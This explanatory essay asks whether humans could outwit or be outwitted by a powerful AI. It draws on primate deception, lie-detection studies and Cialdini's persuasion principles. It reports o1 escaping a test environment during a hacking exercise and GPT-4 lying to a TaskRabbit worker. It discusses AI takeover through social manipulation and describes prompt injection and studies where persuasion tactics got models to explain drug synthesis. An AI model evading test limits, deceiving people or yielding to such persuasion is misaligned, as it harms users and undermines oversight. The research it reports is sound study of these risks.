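# Could Humans Outwit or Manipulate a Powerful AI, or Would It Manipulate Them?

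## What is the claim that people could outwit a powerful AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can already write, argue, negotiate and carry out tasks on a computer, and several companies are trying to build one that does nearly all mental work better than people do. Here, an "advanced system" means an AI that doesn't yet exist and would exceed the best people at most mental tasks, including social ones. If someone builds one, its goals may conflict with people's, and then it matters which can outwit the other. To outwit another agent is to get the better of it by foreseeing or shaping its choices, without force, so a bluff at poker counts but pulling out a machine's power cable doesn't.

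Some people think humans would remain better at trickery than a powerful AI because humans, unlike machines, descend from a very long line of cunning survivors. Others think the AI would do most of the manipulating, because it could learn how human minds work and exploit their evolved weaknesses.

### Language models and agents

Most of the argument today is about language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a huge set of numbers used to predict the next word fragment, or token, in a text. To train one, developers run vast amounts of text through it and adjust the numbers each time it predicts wrongly. Nate Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that warns of human extinction from AI. In *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, a conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, he describes the numbers as trillions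 of little knobs, which a procedure tunes trillions of times. Engineers understand the procedure but not really why the finished model can talk, so they can't delete a bad habit the way a programmer deletes a faulty line of code.

After that stage, a model only continues text. Developers then train it to follow instructions by having people rate its answers and training it to give the kind they rate highly. They also give it problems, have it write out its reasoning, and reinforce the reasoning that led to a solution. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, credit these later stages with a growing share of recent progress.

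An agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal. Today it is usually a language model with tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line. Soares told Mounk about o1, a model that OpenAI put through a hacking exercise in 2024. It had to steal secret files from several servers, but the testers had accidentally left one server off. o1 found a way out of the test environment, started that server and added a command that made it output the secret file. o1's training had consisted mostly of maths puzzles.

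Two facts about this training are relevant to who can fool whom. The text includes much of what humans have written about lying, selling, courting and swindling, and the ratings reward answers that people like, which are not always true.

### Two claims in one

People who say that humans could outwit such a system usually mean one of two things, and often both at once.

According to the cunning argument, people have the advantage over a powerful AI because of how they evolved. For hundreds of millions of years, natural selection acted on animals whose food, mates and survival could depend on deceiving others or detecting deception. Everyone alive descends from the animals that succeeded. No machine has gone through anything comparable, so on this view people have a feel for bluffing and bad faith that a machine can't get from reading, however much it reads.

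The weak-spot argument is that people could outwit a powerful AI by exploiting its weaknesses, and it could be right even if people had no special talent. Training leaves an AI with habits, and perhaps with drives, and someone who knows them can exploit them without being cleverer than the AI.

The claim is that people could outwit a powerful AI even if it is cleverer than they are overall. They would need only one trick that works once, at a moment they choose.

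### Reassurance from evolution

The best-known published versions don't go as far as claiming that people could outwit a powerful AI. In the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that people conflate intelligence with dominance because intelligence helped our primate ancestors win social dominance. In their view, intelligence is a means to a goal and doesn't supply one. AI never went through natural selection, they argue, so it never needed a survival instinct and will serve whatever goals people give it.

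Zador and LeCun offer the lack of a survival instinct as a reason not to fear an AI takeover. They don't say that a machine without this instinct would be easy to fool, and that wouldn't follow. An accountant who is bad at self-defence can still spot a forged invoice. If a system is indifferent to being switched off, people even lose one way to manipulate it, because they can't bargain with it by threatening to switch it off. Researchers disagree about whether a system would stay indifferent.

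In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), the philosopher Maarten Boudry finds comfort in a different comparison, between AI development and dog breeding. He argues that developers, customers and regulators decide which systems get successors, and that they favour friendly ones. He is arguing against Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who thinks competition between companies and between armies already amounts to natural selection and favours deceptive systems. If so, the premise that machines never had to compete is out of date.

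Boudry (2026), in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, counts obedience and, in ChatGPT's case, even obsequiousness among the traits that developers select for. If Boudry is right, AIs are less likely to be malicious but may be easier to trick, just as an animal bred to please is easy to lure. The weak-spot argument also doesn't require a machine that fears death. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a paper on how AI agents influence one another, points out that agents have tasks to complete, tools they rely on and performance scores. Another party can threaten any of these.

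### The cockroach, the emus and the cat

Akshaya Kadidal, a data scientist, comes closer to the cunning argument in a talk, *Reviewing Existential Risk from Superintelligent Machines through Evolutionary Example*. Kadidal's example is the German cockroach, which has survived a couple of centuries of human attempts to exterminate it with poison and, lately, lasers. Asked how long a species would last against a vastly more intelligent one trying to exterminate it, an audience member had guessed three generations. Kadidal argues that intelligence is one niche among many, like having a trunk, and that humans have inherited a resilience from their ancestors' struggles that language models lack. In *Existential Risk from Super intelligent Machines*, Kadidal (2024) calls today's systems pampered children who may not know what hunger is.

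But Kadidal ends the talk on cooperation rather than trickery, arguing that humans beat the Neanderthals, who had bigger brains, because humans could gather in their thousands. The event's organiser, Mindstone, advertised the talk with the question of whether we will outsmart our AI creations or they will outsmart us.

The analogy depends heavily on how cockroaches survive. Poisoned baits became popular in the early 1980s, and many contained glucose. Some cockroach populations then evolved an aversion to glucose, because the insects that disliked it avoided the bait and bred. Jensen, Wada-Katsumata and colleagues (2017), in *Persistence of a sugar-rejecting cockroach genotype under various dietary regimes*, kept 48 caged populations without bait and found that within a year the ordinary, sugar-eating kind was becoming more common on every diet they tried. So the aversion is a disadvantage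 once the poison is gone. The same species has developed resistance to 42 insecticide ingredients, according to *Insecticide Resistance and Management Strategies in Urban Ecosystems*.

The cockroaches didn't outwit anyone. Huge numbers died, and the survivors had inherited a taste that happened to protect them. People breed far too slowly to adapt this way, and would presumably not accept so many deaths. The exterminators were also limited in how they could use poison, because the cockroaches lived close to people and pets. *Changes in the Peripheral Chemosensory System Drive Adaptive Shifts in Food Preferences* notes that the German cockroach lives only in places that humans occupy. The cockroach is decent evidence that a species can survive a much cleverer enemy, but no evidence that it would have any say in how that enemy runs the place they share.

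The examples of the emus and the cat come from *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, on the site Idle Words, that mocks the fear of runaway AI. In 1932 the Australian army tried to kill the emus that were eating the wheat in Western Australia. The birds scattered into small groups and ran, and the soldiers gave up after about a month. Cegłowski counts this as a defeat for humans using all their wiles and technology.

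It was hardly all of them. The force was an officer and two men with two machine guns, up against some 20,000 birds, and the officer claimed 986 kills. In 1934, under an older scheme that simply paid people for dead emus, hunters claimed 57,034 bounties in six months. Farmers also put up fences. The emus did get the better of one badly chosen method, which is worth remembering, since a clever system can also choose badly. They had no answer when the method changed. This is roughly the reply in MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017): repeated encounters favour the more intelligent and adaptive side, as rats found when people moved on from clubs and cats to traps, poison and birth control. (There are still plenty of rats, one might add on Cegłowski's behalf.)

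Cegłowski compares an AI on a server to Stephen Hawking trying to get an unwilling cat into a carrier. Hawking could know everything about feline motivation and still fail, because he can't grab the cat or persuade it. The AI has no body either, so it would have to persuade people to do things, and Cegłowski argues that a mind far above ours might understand us no better than we understand cats. Einstein, who could use his arms, would have to resort to force, and the cat could do pretty well against him.

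MIRI answers that people aren't cats. People act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so anyone with a text channel can persuade, hire or blackmail them. The cat is safe from Hawking because it can't understand what he offers, but an AI with an internet connection could pay somebody to lift the cat. The gap in understanding also looks narrower than Cegłowski supposed in 2016, because language models learn from an enormous written record of humans, while cats leave no such record. The example still shows that knowing a great deal about a creature doesn't by itself give anyone control over it. But the cat wins by refusing, which Cegłowski also recommends at the end of the talk, and refusing is a different skill from tricking the other party.

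### The opposing view

Cegłowski is arguing against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control, including social manipulation. According to the chapter summary *Superintelligence 8*, an AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and encourage the courses of action it wants. These powers are relative to the other agents nearby, so the AI only needs to understand people better than the people around it do. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where the chapter on a conflict with such an AI is titled "We'd Lose". The book's companion page, *Resources for Chapter 6*, describes trying to counter or contain one as a dicey affair.

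The argument for this view starts from the same evolutionary premise but draws the opposite conclusion. Natural selection gave people much the same tendencies, such as deference to authority, attachment to those who are kind to us, and fear of exclusion. Each is a possible evolved vulnerability, a tendency that selection plausibly favoured and that someone else can exploit. Because people share these tendencies, a trick that works on one person has a fair chance of working on the next. Psychologists, advertisers, novelists and con men have long written about them, and AI systems are now trained on that writing.

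Soares also argues that a model could learn more from that record than its writers knew. A nurse can note what happened to a patient after a dose of epinephrine just by looking, but a model that must predict the note needs some grasp of what epinephrine does. Predicting text is often harder than writing it, so predicting it perfectly would take more than human ability, though Soares doesn't claim that present methods will achieve this. Vincent Ginis, a professor at VUB, a university in Brussels, argued in 2026 that models may become persuasive simply as their general abilities improve. Anthropic's model Mythos became good at hacking through general gains in coding and reasoning, without special training. Ginis expects models to become good at exploiting the human brain in the same way, and he calls the brain another complex system full of vulnerabilities.

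Ice cream is an example of using an evolved tendency. Our ancestors benefited from liking sugar, salt and fat, and food companies now sell products that appeal to that taste. (Soares uses this example to make a different point, that AIs will end up with strange wants of their own.) Companies can sell ice cream without lying, so the argument needs more than one word for influence.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception, social engineering

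Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by giving them reasons or information they can inspect and reject. For example, a friend might show you the repair bills for a car you are about to buy. You can check the bills and still decide to buy the car.

Manipulation influences people by bypassing or exploiting their judgement, with or without lies. A salesman might give you lunch, ask after your children and let you feel that walking out now would be rude. Everything he says may be true, but he is relying on your sense of debt to make the sale. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents an interface for exposing such tactics in language models, adds that manipulation is often covert, so the target may not realise how or why their judgement shifted.

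Deception means deliberately causing a false belief, as when someone selling a car winds back the odometer. *Inter-Agent Influence* notes that this takes some skill, because a deceiver has to work out what the target can't check and then keep the false story consistent.

Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring people into handing over access, money, information or approval. For example, a caller might claim to be from your bank's fraud department and ask for the code that has just arrived on your phone.

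Researchers don't all define manipulation and related terms the same way. In the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) use "persuasion" as the umbrella term for any attempt to change beliefs or behaviour. They call persuasion that relies on giving reasons "rational persuasion" and treat deception as a special case of manipulation. They treat coercion separately because it forcibly narrows a person's options.

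One famous case shows why we should apply these labels carefully. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has often told how OpenAI's GPT-4, unable to solve a captcha (the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots), hired a worker on TaskRabbit and claimed to have a vision impairment when the worker asked if it was a robot. Harari takes this as proof that AI can manipulate people. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) reports from the transcripts that the researchers had told the model to hire someone, supplied the account, a credit card and the name Mary Brown, and prompted it when it lost track of the task. GPT-4 came up with the vision impairment itself. So it did deceive the worker as part of a social engineering attempt, but people had devised most of the plan.

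### What each view has to show

Soares defines superintelligence as AI that is better than the best human at every mental task. Tricking people and seeing through tricks are both mental tasks, so the claim that human cunning could defeat a superintelligence fails by definition. Defenders of the claim can argue that training on text will never produce such a system, because some part of human cunning comes only from having had something to lose. Or they can accept a looser definition, such as an advanced system that is better than humans at "most mental tasks", and argue that bluffing is among the exceptions. Either way, they need examples of people beating capable systems through social skill, and some sign that the advantage lasts as the systems improve.

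The weak-spot argument requires more than evidence that tricks work on today's models. The weak spots must also survive in much stronger systems, people must be able to find them in time, and the trick must work on a system that may have read about it.

Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares also need evidence that an AI could predict what one wary person will do, not just know about human weaknesses in general, and that it could get someone to hand over a password or a factory, not just change their opinion. The usual human defences (saying no, asking a colleague, waiting a day) would also have to fail often enough to matter. The full takeover story further requires a system with some reason to try, and Zador and LeCun deny that it would have one. Both sides could still be partly right, because the same agent could fall for a trick that a child would spot and, an hour later, persuade an engineer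 to reveal a password.

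## What did evolution leave people with, as deceivers and as targets?

Proponents of the cunning argument assume that natural selection made people good at trickery, while opponents assume it made them easy to trick. Biologists and psychologists have studied both ideas since the 1970s, mostly without considering machines. Their work suggests that people are passable liars and poor at spotting lies in the moment. It also suggests that people are harder to influence than many psychologists once believed, though they have some well-known weaknesses.

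### Did deception make primates clever?

An adult human's brain uses about 20% of the energy the body burns at rest, and a child's can use 66%, according to *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022). Brains that need this much energy may have helped primates (lemurs, monkeys and apes, including humans) deal with one another. In 1976 the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey suggested that a primate's hardest problems come from other primates. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten developed this into the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, in which members of a group compete for food and mates, those who outmanoeuvre the rest leave more offspring, and each generation therefore faces slightly cleverer rivals.

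Byrne and Whiten asked primate researchers for every case they had seen of tactical deception, in which an animal uses normal behaviour in a misleading way. In one, a young baboon watched an adult dig up a root, then screamed as if she had attacked him. His mother chased the adult away, and he ate the root. The reports are anecdotes, but *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* notes that the frequency of such deception rises with the relative size of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer.

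The same paper objects that the hypothesis doesn't explain why primates live in close groups. If group life mainly meant being exploited, an animal would do better to avoid it, and animals could exploit each other in a loose herd. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis puts more weight on cooperation. On this view, primates needed large brains to hold together groups whose members know and depend on one another, and deceit is only part of that.

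The brain measurements give mixed support. Grabowski and colleagues compared 128 primate species, accounting for how long each lineage had had its current way of life. Differences in body size explained most of the variation in brain size, and diet, mating system and group size together explained 31% of the rest. Species with more complex social systems tended to have larger brains, and leaf-eaters tended to have smaller ones, perhaps because digesting leaves also takes a lot of energy. But group size, the measure behind Dunbar's early findings, had a slightly negative effect, apparently because of lemurs and their relatives.

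Lemurs also supply some of the better evidence for the social explanation. MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013), in *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, tested 96 animals from six species. Those from species with larger groups did better at taking food when a human competitor wasn't looking, but no better on a nonsocial task. Outside the primates, the social explanation can fail, as *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* reports for octopuses and their relatives.

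So social life probably helped make primates clever, but that is a weaker claim than saying trickery did. A model in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* links social life to trickery. If animals cooperate only with partners who seem to have behaved well, a cheat who can hide the cheating does better than one who can't. Species that cooperate in more ways should then deceive more, and the paper finds that pattern in Byrne and Whiten's catalogue. The model also requires that deception work less well as it becomes more common.

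### The arms race

In 1984 the biologists John Krebs and Richard Dawkins described animal communication as a contest between manipulators and mind-readers. Manipulators send signals that get other animals to do what suits the sender, and mind-readers use small clues to predict what other animals will do next. Any improvement on one side gives an advantage to individuals on the other side who can counter it, so both sides keep improving. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people may have evolved to deceive themselves, because someone who believes a falsehood shows no sign of lying when repeating it, though this idea is hard to test.

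Despite arms races of this kind, most communication within a species is honest, as *Aggressive Mimicry and the Evolution of the Human Cognitive Niche* (Moser, Buckner and colleagues, 2023) points out, though it also calls extensive deception a hallmark of human cognition. If listeners lost out on average by responding to a signal, selection would favour ignoring it, and then nobody would gain by sending it. Even vervet monkeys stop acting on alarm calls from an individual that has raised several false alarms.

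An arms race also prepares each side only for the opponents it meets. Human skills at lying and detecting lies evolved against other humans, who had faces, limited memories and reputations to lose. The cunning argument works only if those skills carry over to an opponent with none of these, and the evolutionary theory doesn't guarantee that they would.

### How well people spot lies

If evolution had made people expert lie detectors, experiments should show it. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 published and unpublished reports, in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying. In a typical experiment, about 40 people, usually students, each heard 16 strangers speak for just under a minute. Half of the statements were lies. The judges had no special training or equipment and had to decide on the spot.

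People judging whether a statement was true or a lie were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they leaned towards believing the speaker. Fewer than one in seven groups averaged above 60%, and the best group averaged 73%. Police officers, judges, psychiatrists and others who deal with liars at work did no better than other people judging the same statements. Accuracy with silent video was about 50.5%, so seeing a speaker's face and hands barely helped. Having seen the speaker before helped a little.

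People may be bad at catching lies because they look for the wrong signs or because liars give off few reliable ones. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tested both explanations against decades of results and found that the shortage of reliable signs matters more. People expect liars to be tormented, but most aren't. Speakers with a strong reason to want to be believed looked more dishonest on video, but whether they were lying made little difference.

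This partly supports the cunning argument, since an ordinary person can lie without giving much away. But judges in these experiments still disbelieved almost half of the lies, along with nearly 40% of the truths. Bond and DePaulo suggest that liars and detectors may have reached an equilibrium. If liars were much better, fewer people would bother with the truth, and if detectors were much better, few would try to lie.

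The experiments also leave out the way people usually catch liars. People asked how they discovered a real lie rarely mention the liar's behaviour at the time. They usually found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from somebody else. A person who has time and other people to ask is much harder to fool than you would expect from the 54%.

### Why trusting people usually pays

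Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, at first attributed people's readiness to believe to lazy thinking. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, he describes coming to see trust as a sensible default instead, because communication couldn't work without it and most people are honest most of the time. By default, it doesn't even occur to us that someone might be lying.

In a well-known diary study, American students recorded an average of about two lies a day. *A few prolific liars in Japan* explains that a small number of people tell most of the lies, which pulls the average up. On Levine's account, the typical person lies much less often.

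Suppose, for illustration, that 95 of every 100 statements you hear are honest. If you believe everything, you are right 95 times. If you judge each speaker by manner, as well as the people in Bond and DePaulo's experiments did, you accept about 58 of the 95 truths and catch two of the five lies, so you are right only 60 times. This kind of vigilance makes you less accurate than believing everyone, and it is rude to the honest people you doubt.

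However, the believer does fall for all five lies. Levine (2021) accepts this in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, saying that by default people correctly believe honest messages and are duped by lies. Levine's example in *When to believe lies* is that few readers will have questioned whether he wrote *Duped*, his book on the theory, until he mentions it. Only a trigger makes people suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie, a story that doesn't fit the facts, or a warning from a third person. A capable deceiver would therefore focus on avoiding triggers.

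*Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* reports that in large studies of lie detection, trusting people believed more statements, true and false alike, and were no more accurate than less trusting people. Earlier, smaller experiments by the social scientist Toshio Yamagishi had found that the most trusting participants were also the best judges of whom to trust, as Harkness (2020) recounts. Trusting people might get more practice at spotting cheats, which could explain his result.

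### Are people gullible?

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans evolved a set of mental mechanisms for checking what others tell them, and that these run alongside trust all the time. On their account, people are not the easy targets that Levine's theory can make them seem. They compare this vigilance to walking down a crowded street. You trust strangers not to bump into you, but you also keep track of where they are going, mostly without noticing, and pay more attention when someone is behaving oddly. They argue that even people who trust by default would have to notice when to be suspicious, and couldn't do that if they weren't already keeping watch.

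Part of the dispute concerns an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert. Participants read supposed translations from the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word TRUE or FALSE. When Gilbert's team distracted them at that moment, they tended to remember false statements as true, as though the mind accepts first and checks afterwards. Sperber and colleagues answer that the participants had no interest in what a Monishna was. When other researchers used statements whose falsehood would be informative, people no longer accepted them automatically.

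Children also check what they hear from an early age. At 16 months they notice when someone uses a familiar word wrongly, and by two they often correct people. At three they prefer to get information from people who are kind and competent, and by four they can predict that a dishonest person will give false information.

Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, went further in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he argues that people are, if anything, too hard to influence, and that preachers, politicians and advertisers almost never change public opinion much. He says even Nazi propaganda made little difference to what Germans thought. Other research fits this view. People give too little weight to advice, which *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* explains as a precaution against advisers with their own interests.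 *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites an analysis of more than 190,000 participants, which found that people judging information online reject truths more often than they accept falsehoods.

But the average person's resistance to a mass campaign is weak evidence of how well one person can resist a skilled manipulator. *Vigilant conservatism* names two things that overcome this resistance, trust in the adviser and good arguments. Anyone who can supply both, or convincing imitations of both, has a way to overcome it. Mercier considers it harmless that people respond to small nudges, such as a product's place on a shelf, because the brands are nearly identical. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agrees that this isn't gullibility but points out that the same responsiveness gives manipulators opportunities.

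People reported losing $16.6 billion to internet crime in 2024, according to the FBI's complaint centre, and many victims never report it. Mercier himself once gave twenty euros to a stranger who claimed to be a doctor with a lost wallet. He could still be right that most people are hard to fool, because a fraudster can write to a million people and profit from the few who answer. In 2012 the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued that scammers make their emails absurd on purpose, so that only the most credulous people reply and the scammers waste no time on the rest.

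The psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which began in 1961, are harder to dismiss. An experimenter told participants to give a man in the next room stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the most famous version, 26 of 40 people continued to the maximum of 450 volts. Far fewer did so when the experimenter gave the orders by telephone, and participants stopped when two experimenters disagreed in front of them.

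Several researchers dispute the usual lesson of Milgram's experiments, that people obey blindly. Alex Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that such cruelty takes enthusiasm as well as obedience, according to PsyPost's *Human obedience* (2012). An article in CNRS News, the magazine of France's national research organisation, describes obedience in Milgram's sense as being brought to want what someone asks of you. Many participants also doubted that the shocks were real, and those who believed in them were more likely to stop. This is only partly reassuring, because someone who can make a cause seem worthwhile, as Milgram's experimenter did with science, doesn't need to give many orders.

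### The main weaknesses, one by one

The psychologist Robert Cialdini spent almost three years training undercover with salespeople, fundraisers and advertisers. In *Influence* (1984) he sorted their methods into six principles: reciprocity, commitment and consistency, social proof, authority, liking and scarcity. He later added a seventh, unity, and researchers have since tried all seven on language models. Cialdini's principles describe what works on people. Explaining why it works is more speculative, but most of the principles match a plausible evolved vulnerability.

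Deference to authority would have helped people learn from those who knew more and avoid fights with those who were stronger. In a 1966 study by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling, a caller posing as a doctor phoned 22 nurses who didn't know him and told each to give a patient twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Twenty-one were about to do it when an observer stopped them. Other researchers repeated the test in 1977, but the nurses knew the drug and could consult colleagues, and only two of 18 obeyed. Deference seems to be strongest when people are alone and unsure of the facts.

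Trivers explained in 1971 that natural selection can favour both returning favours and feeling bad about not returning them, because helping someone benefits you if they help you later. People feel this way even when they didn't ask for the favour. In an experiment by Dennis Regan, a stranger brought some participants a Coke they hadn't requested and later asked them to buy raffle tickets. These participants bought about twice as many tickets as people who had received nothing.

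Conformity, which Cialdini calls social proof, saves people from having to learn everything firsthand. If everyone in the village avoids a mushroom, it makes sense to avoid it too. In Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, participants had to say which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors all gave the same wrong answer. They went along with the actors about a third of the time. Harford (2015), in *The truth about our norm core*, draws the more hopeful lesson that facts can beat groupthink, and Cognition and Culture's *On conformism among social psychologists* welcomes a reassessment of the experiment as evidence that people tend to tell the truth when others don't. The results lend support to both readings, since most answers were correct and a single ally removed most of the effect.

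Following a majority is risky because someone can fake one. If ten people all got their opinion from the same source, their agreement is about as much evidence as one person's opinion. *Majority rules*, a review of how people weigh shared opinions, found that people sometimes take a shared source into account and sometimes ignore it.

In-group loyalty corresponds to unity, the sense that someone is one of us. Our ancestors depended on their group for food and defence. The feeling is easy to produce. In 1971 Henri Tajfel divided schoolboys into groups, supposedly by which of two painters they preferred, and they favoured their own group when handing out money. *Creating a Compassionate World* links loyalty to false beliefs, because giving up a belief that marks membership of a group also means giving up some of the belonging.

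Infants form attachments to the people they need to survive, and the same need for closeness lasts into adult friendships and love. Others can exploit that need. Cialdini's principle of liking covers the milder cases, such as buying kitchenware from a friend who sells it. In romance fraud, a criminal spends weeks or months being attentive to someone before asking for money. By then, to recognize the request as fraudulent, the victim would have to accept that the relationship was false too.

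Fear makes people act before they think, which helps them escape predators but also lets scammers rush them. A caller posing as the bank's fraud department says that thieves are emptying your account now, so that you won't hang up and call the bank. Sellers applying Cialdini's scarcity principle use a milder fear, of losing a chance, when they say that only two rooms are left at this price.

Commitment and consistency is harder to explain by evolution, though a reputation for keeping your word is obviously useful. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly road-safety sign on their front lawns. About 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had agreed to display a tiny sign two weeks earlier.

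### Cheap false alarms and costly misses

In 2000 the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed error management theory, partly to explain why men tend to overestimate women's interest in them. When one kind of mistake reduces an animal's reproductive success much more than the other, natural selection should favour a bias towards the less harmful mistake, even if the animal is then wrong more often.

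Suppose an animal hears a rustle in the grass. If it runs away, it loses 1 unit of energy. If it stays, it loses nothing when the rustle is the wind and 100 units when it's a snake. If five of every 100 rustles are snakes, an animal that always runs loses 100 units over those 100 rustles, while one that never runs loses 500. The animal that always runs does far better, even though it runs unnecessarily 95 times. On average, running is better whenever the chance of a snake is above 1%.

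Such a bias works well until somebody else learns to make the rustling noise. Then they can easily make the animal run whenever they like. A fake call from the bank works the same way. People answer the caller's questions because that seems to risk very little, while hanging up on a real warning could cost them their savings.

The same kind of sum supports trusting people, up to a point. Suppose again that 95 of 100 statements are honest. Doubting an honest one does 2 units of harm, in time spent checking and hurt feelings, and believing a lie does 10. Believing everyone then does 50 units of harm, and doubting everyone does 190. But if believing a lie does more than 38 units of harm, doubting everyone is the better policy. Believing a lie in small talk does far less harm than that, while believing one told to get the passwords to a power station does far more. People who guard such passwords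 have to override a habit that serves them well elsewhere.

Ryan McKay and Charles Efferson have objected that these sums justify cautious behaviour but not mistaken beliefs. The animal could know that the chance of a snake is 5% and run anyway. If they are right, people's errors about risk or romance need another explanation, which may not be evolutionary.

### Evolution or culture?

Most of the evidence for these tendencies shows only that people have them. Showing that selection favoured a habit is much harder than thinking of a reason why it might have. In 1996, for example, Rod Bond and Peter Smith pooled 133 Asch-type conformity experiments from 17 countries and found more conformity in countries with collectivist cultures. In the United States, conformity had declined since the 1950s, far too fast for genetic change to explain. People's weakness at spotting lies may also have several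 causes. The psychologist Paul Ekman blames poor evolutionary preparation, an upbringing that teaches people to overlook lies, and how rarely they find out that they guessed wrong.

Human intelligence may owe more to learning from others than to outwitting them. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* compares these explanations using a resource-sharing game. Children aged three to seven watched other people play, and could then either use what they saw to get more stickers from a partner or just copy it. They mostly copied, even when it won them fewer stickers. Children who were better at understanding other minds copied more selectively but were no better at exploiting their partners. This doesn't settle the matter, because the children may have been too young for strategy, but it isn't what one would expect if social intelligence were mainly for outwitting people.

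A manipulator can exploit a common weakness without knowing whether it is inherited or learned. Still, a learned weakness is more likely to differ between cultures, and people may be able to unlearn it. The distinction matters more for the cunning argument, which assumes that people inherit their feel for trickery. If people learn most of their trickery from one another, much of it may be written down in books, although children also learn by telling lies and getting caught.

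## How do people trick today's AI systems?

People nearly always trick today's AI systems by writing something for them to read. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get an answer that the developer has trained the model to refuse, and ordinary persuasion can be enough. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file and waits for somebody else's agent to open it. If the agent mistakes those instructions for its owner's, it might forward the owner's private messages to a stranger, and the owner may never find out.

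### Sales techniques on language models

Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion also work on language models. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested them on GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which all write out some reasoning before they answer. The researchers, who included Cialdini and were mostly from the Wharton business school, asked the models how to make six regulated substances, including an opioid, a stimulant and an anabolic steroid.

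For each principle, the team wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt with about the same length, tone and context that didn't. In both authority prompts, for example, a famous scientist is standing nearby, but the scientist asks the question in only one of them. Any difference in the answers should therefore come from who is asking, not from the mention of a famous name. The team ran every combination of model, substance, principle and version 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. Another model rated each answer as a refusal, a partial answer (such as the right chemicals without quantities) or a full answer, and its ratings agreed well with those of two people.

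The models complied 35.3% of the time with the control prompts and 51.3% of the time with the persuasive ones. Persuasion increased compliance in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the increase was statistically significant in 19.

The researchers picked substances that the models sometimes refused to explain how to make and sometimes explained, because persuasion can't make a measurable difference to a request that always fails or always works. So neither percentage measures how often chatbots hand out drug recipes in general.

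An earlier pilot, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), found a much larger effect. The researchers held 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, an older model that doesn't reason before answering, and asked it either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. Persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%.

| Principle | 2026, drugs: control | 2026, drugs: persuasion | 2025, insult: control | 2025, insult: persuasion |
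|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 32% | 72% |
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 19% | 100% |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 28% | 50% |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 12% | 23% |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 13% | 85% |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 90% | 96% |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 2% | 47% |

Commitment worked best in both studies. The researchers first made a milder request of the same kind, and a model that granted it usually granted the next one too. Unity could also have a large effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained how to make the steroid 6% of the time when a stranger asked and 66% of the time when a family member did, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

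The results in the table depend heavily on how the researchers turned each principle into a prompt, so the table isn't a ranking of the principles. In the 2026 reciprocity pair, the user does the model a favour in both versions but takes more trouble over it in one, so the 7-point difference is the effect of the extra trouble. The experiment with the free Coke instead compared people who had received a Coke with people who had received nothing.

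The models sometimes noticed the tactic being used on them. In the liking condition, one wrote in its reasoning that the user was trying to butter it up, though flattery still worked a little on average. Meincke and colleagues compare this to people, who also become harder to persuade once they recognise a tactic, which leads persuaders to become subtler.

### Are newer models harder to persuade?

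The increase shrank from about 39 percentage points in the pilot to 16 in the main study. The researchers changed too many things at once for the drop to show that models became less than half as persuadable in a year. They attribute the smaller effect partly to the newer models' reasoning and partly to the pilot's use of an insult, which was an easier request.

Briefly's *These psychological tricks can get LLMs to respond to "forbidden" prompts* quotes the pilot's results for each request separately. Compliance rose from 28.1% to 67.4% for the insult and from 38.5% to 76.5% for lidocaine. GPT-4o mini was about as easy to sway on the drug as on the insult, so the insult can't explain much of the overall increase.

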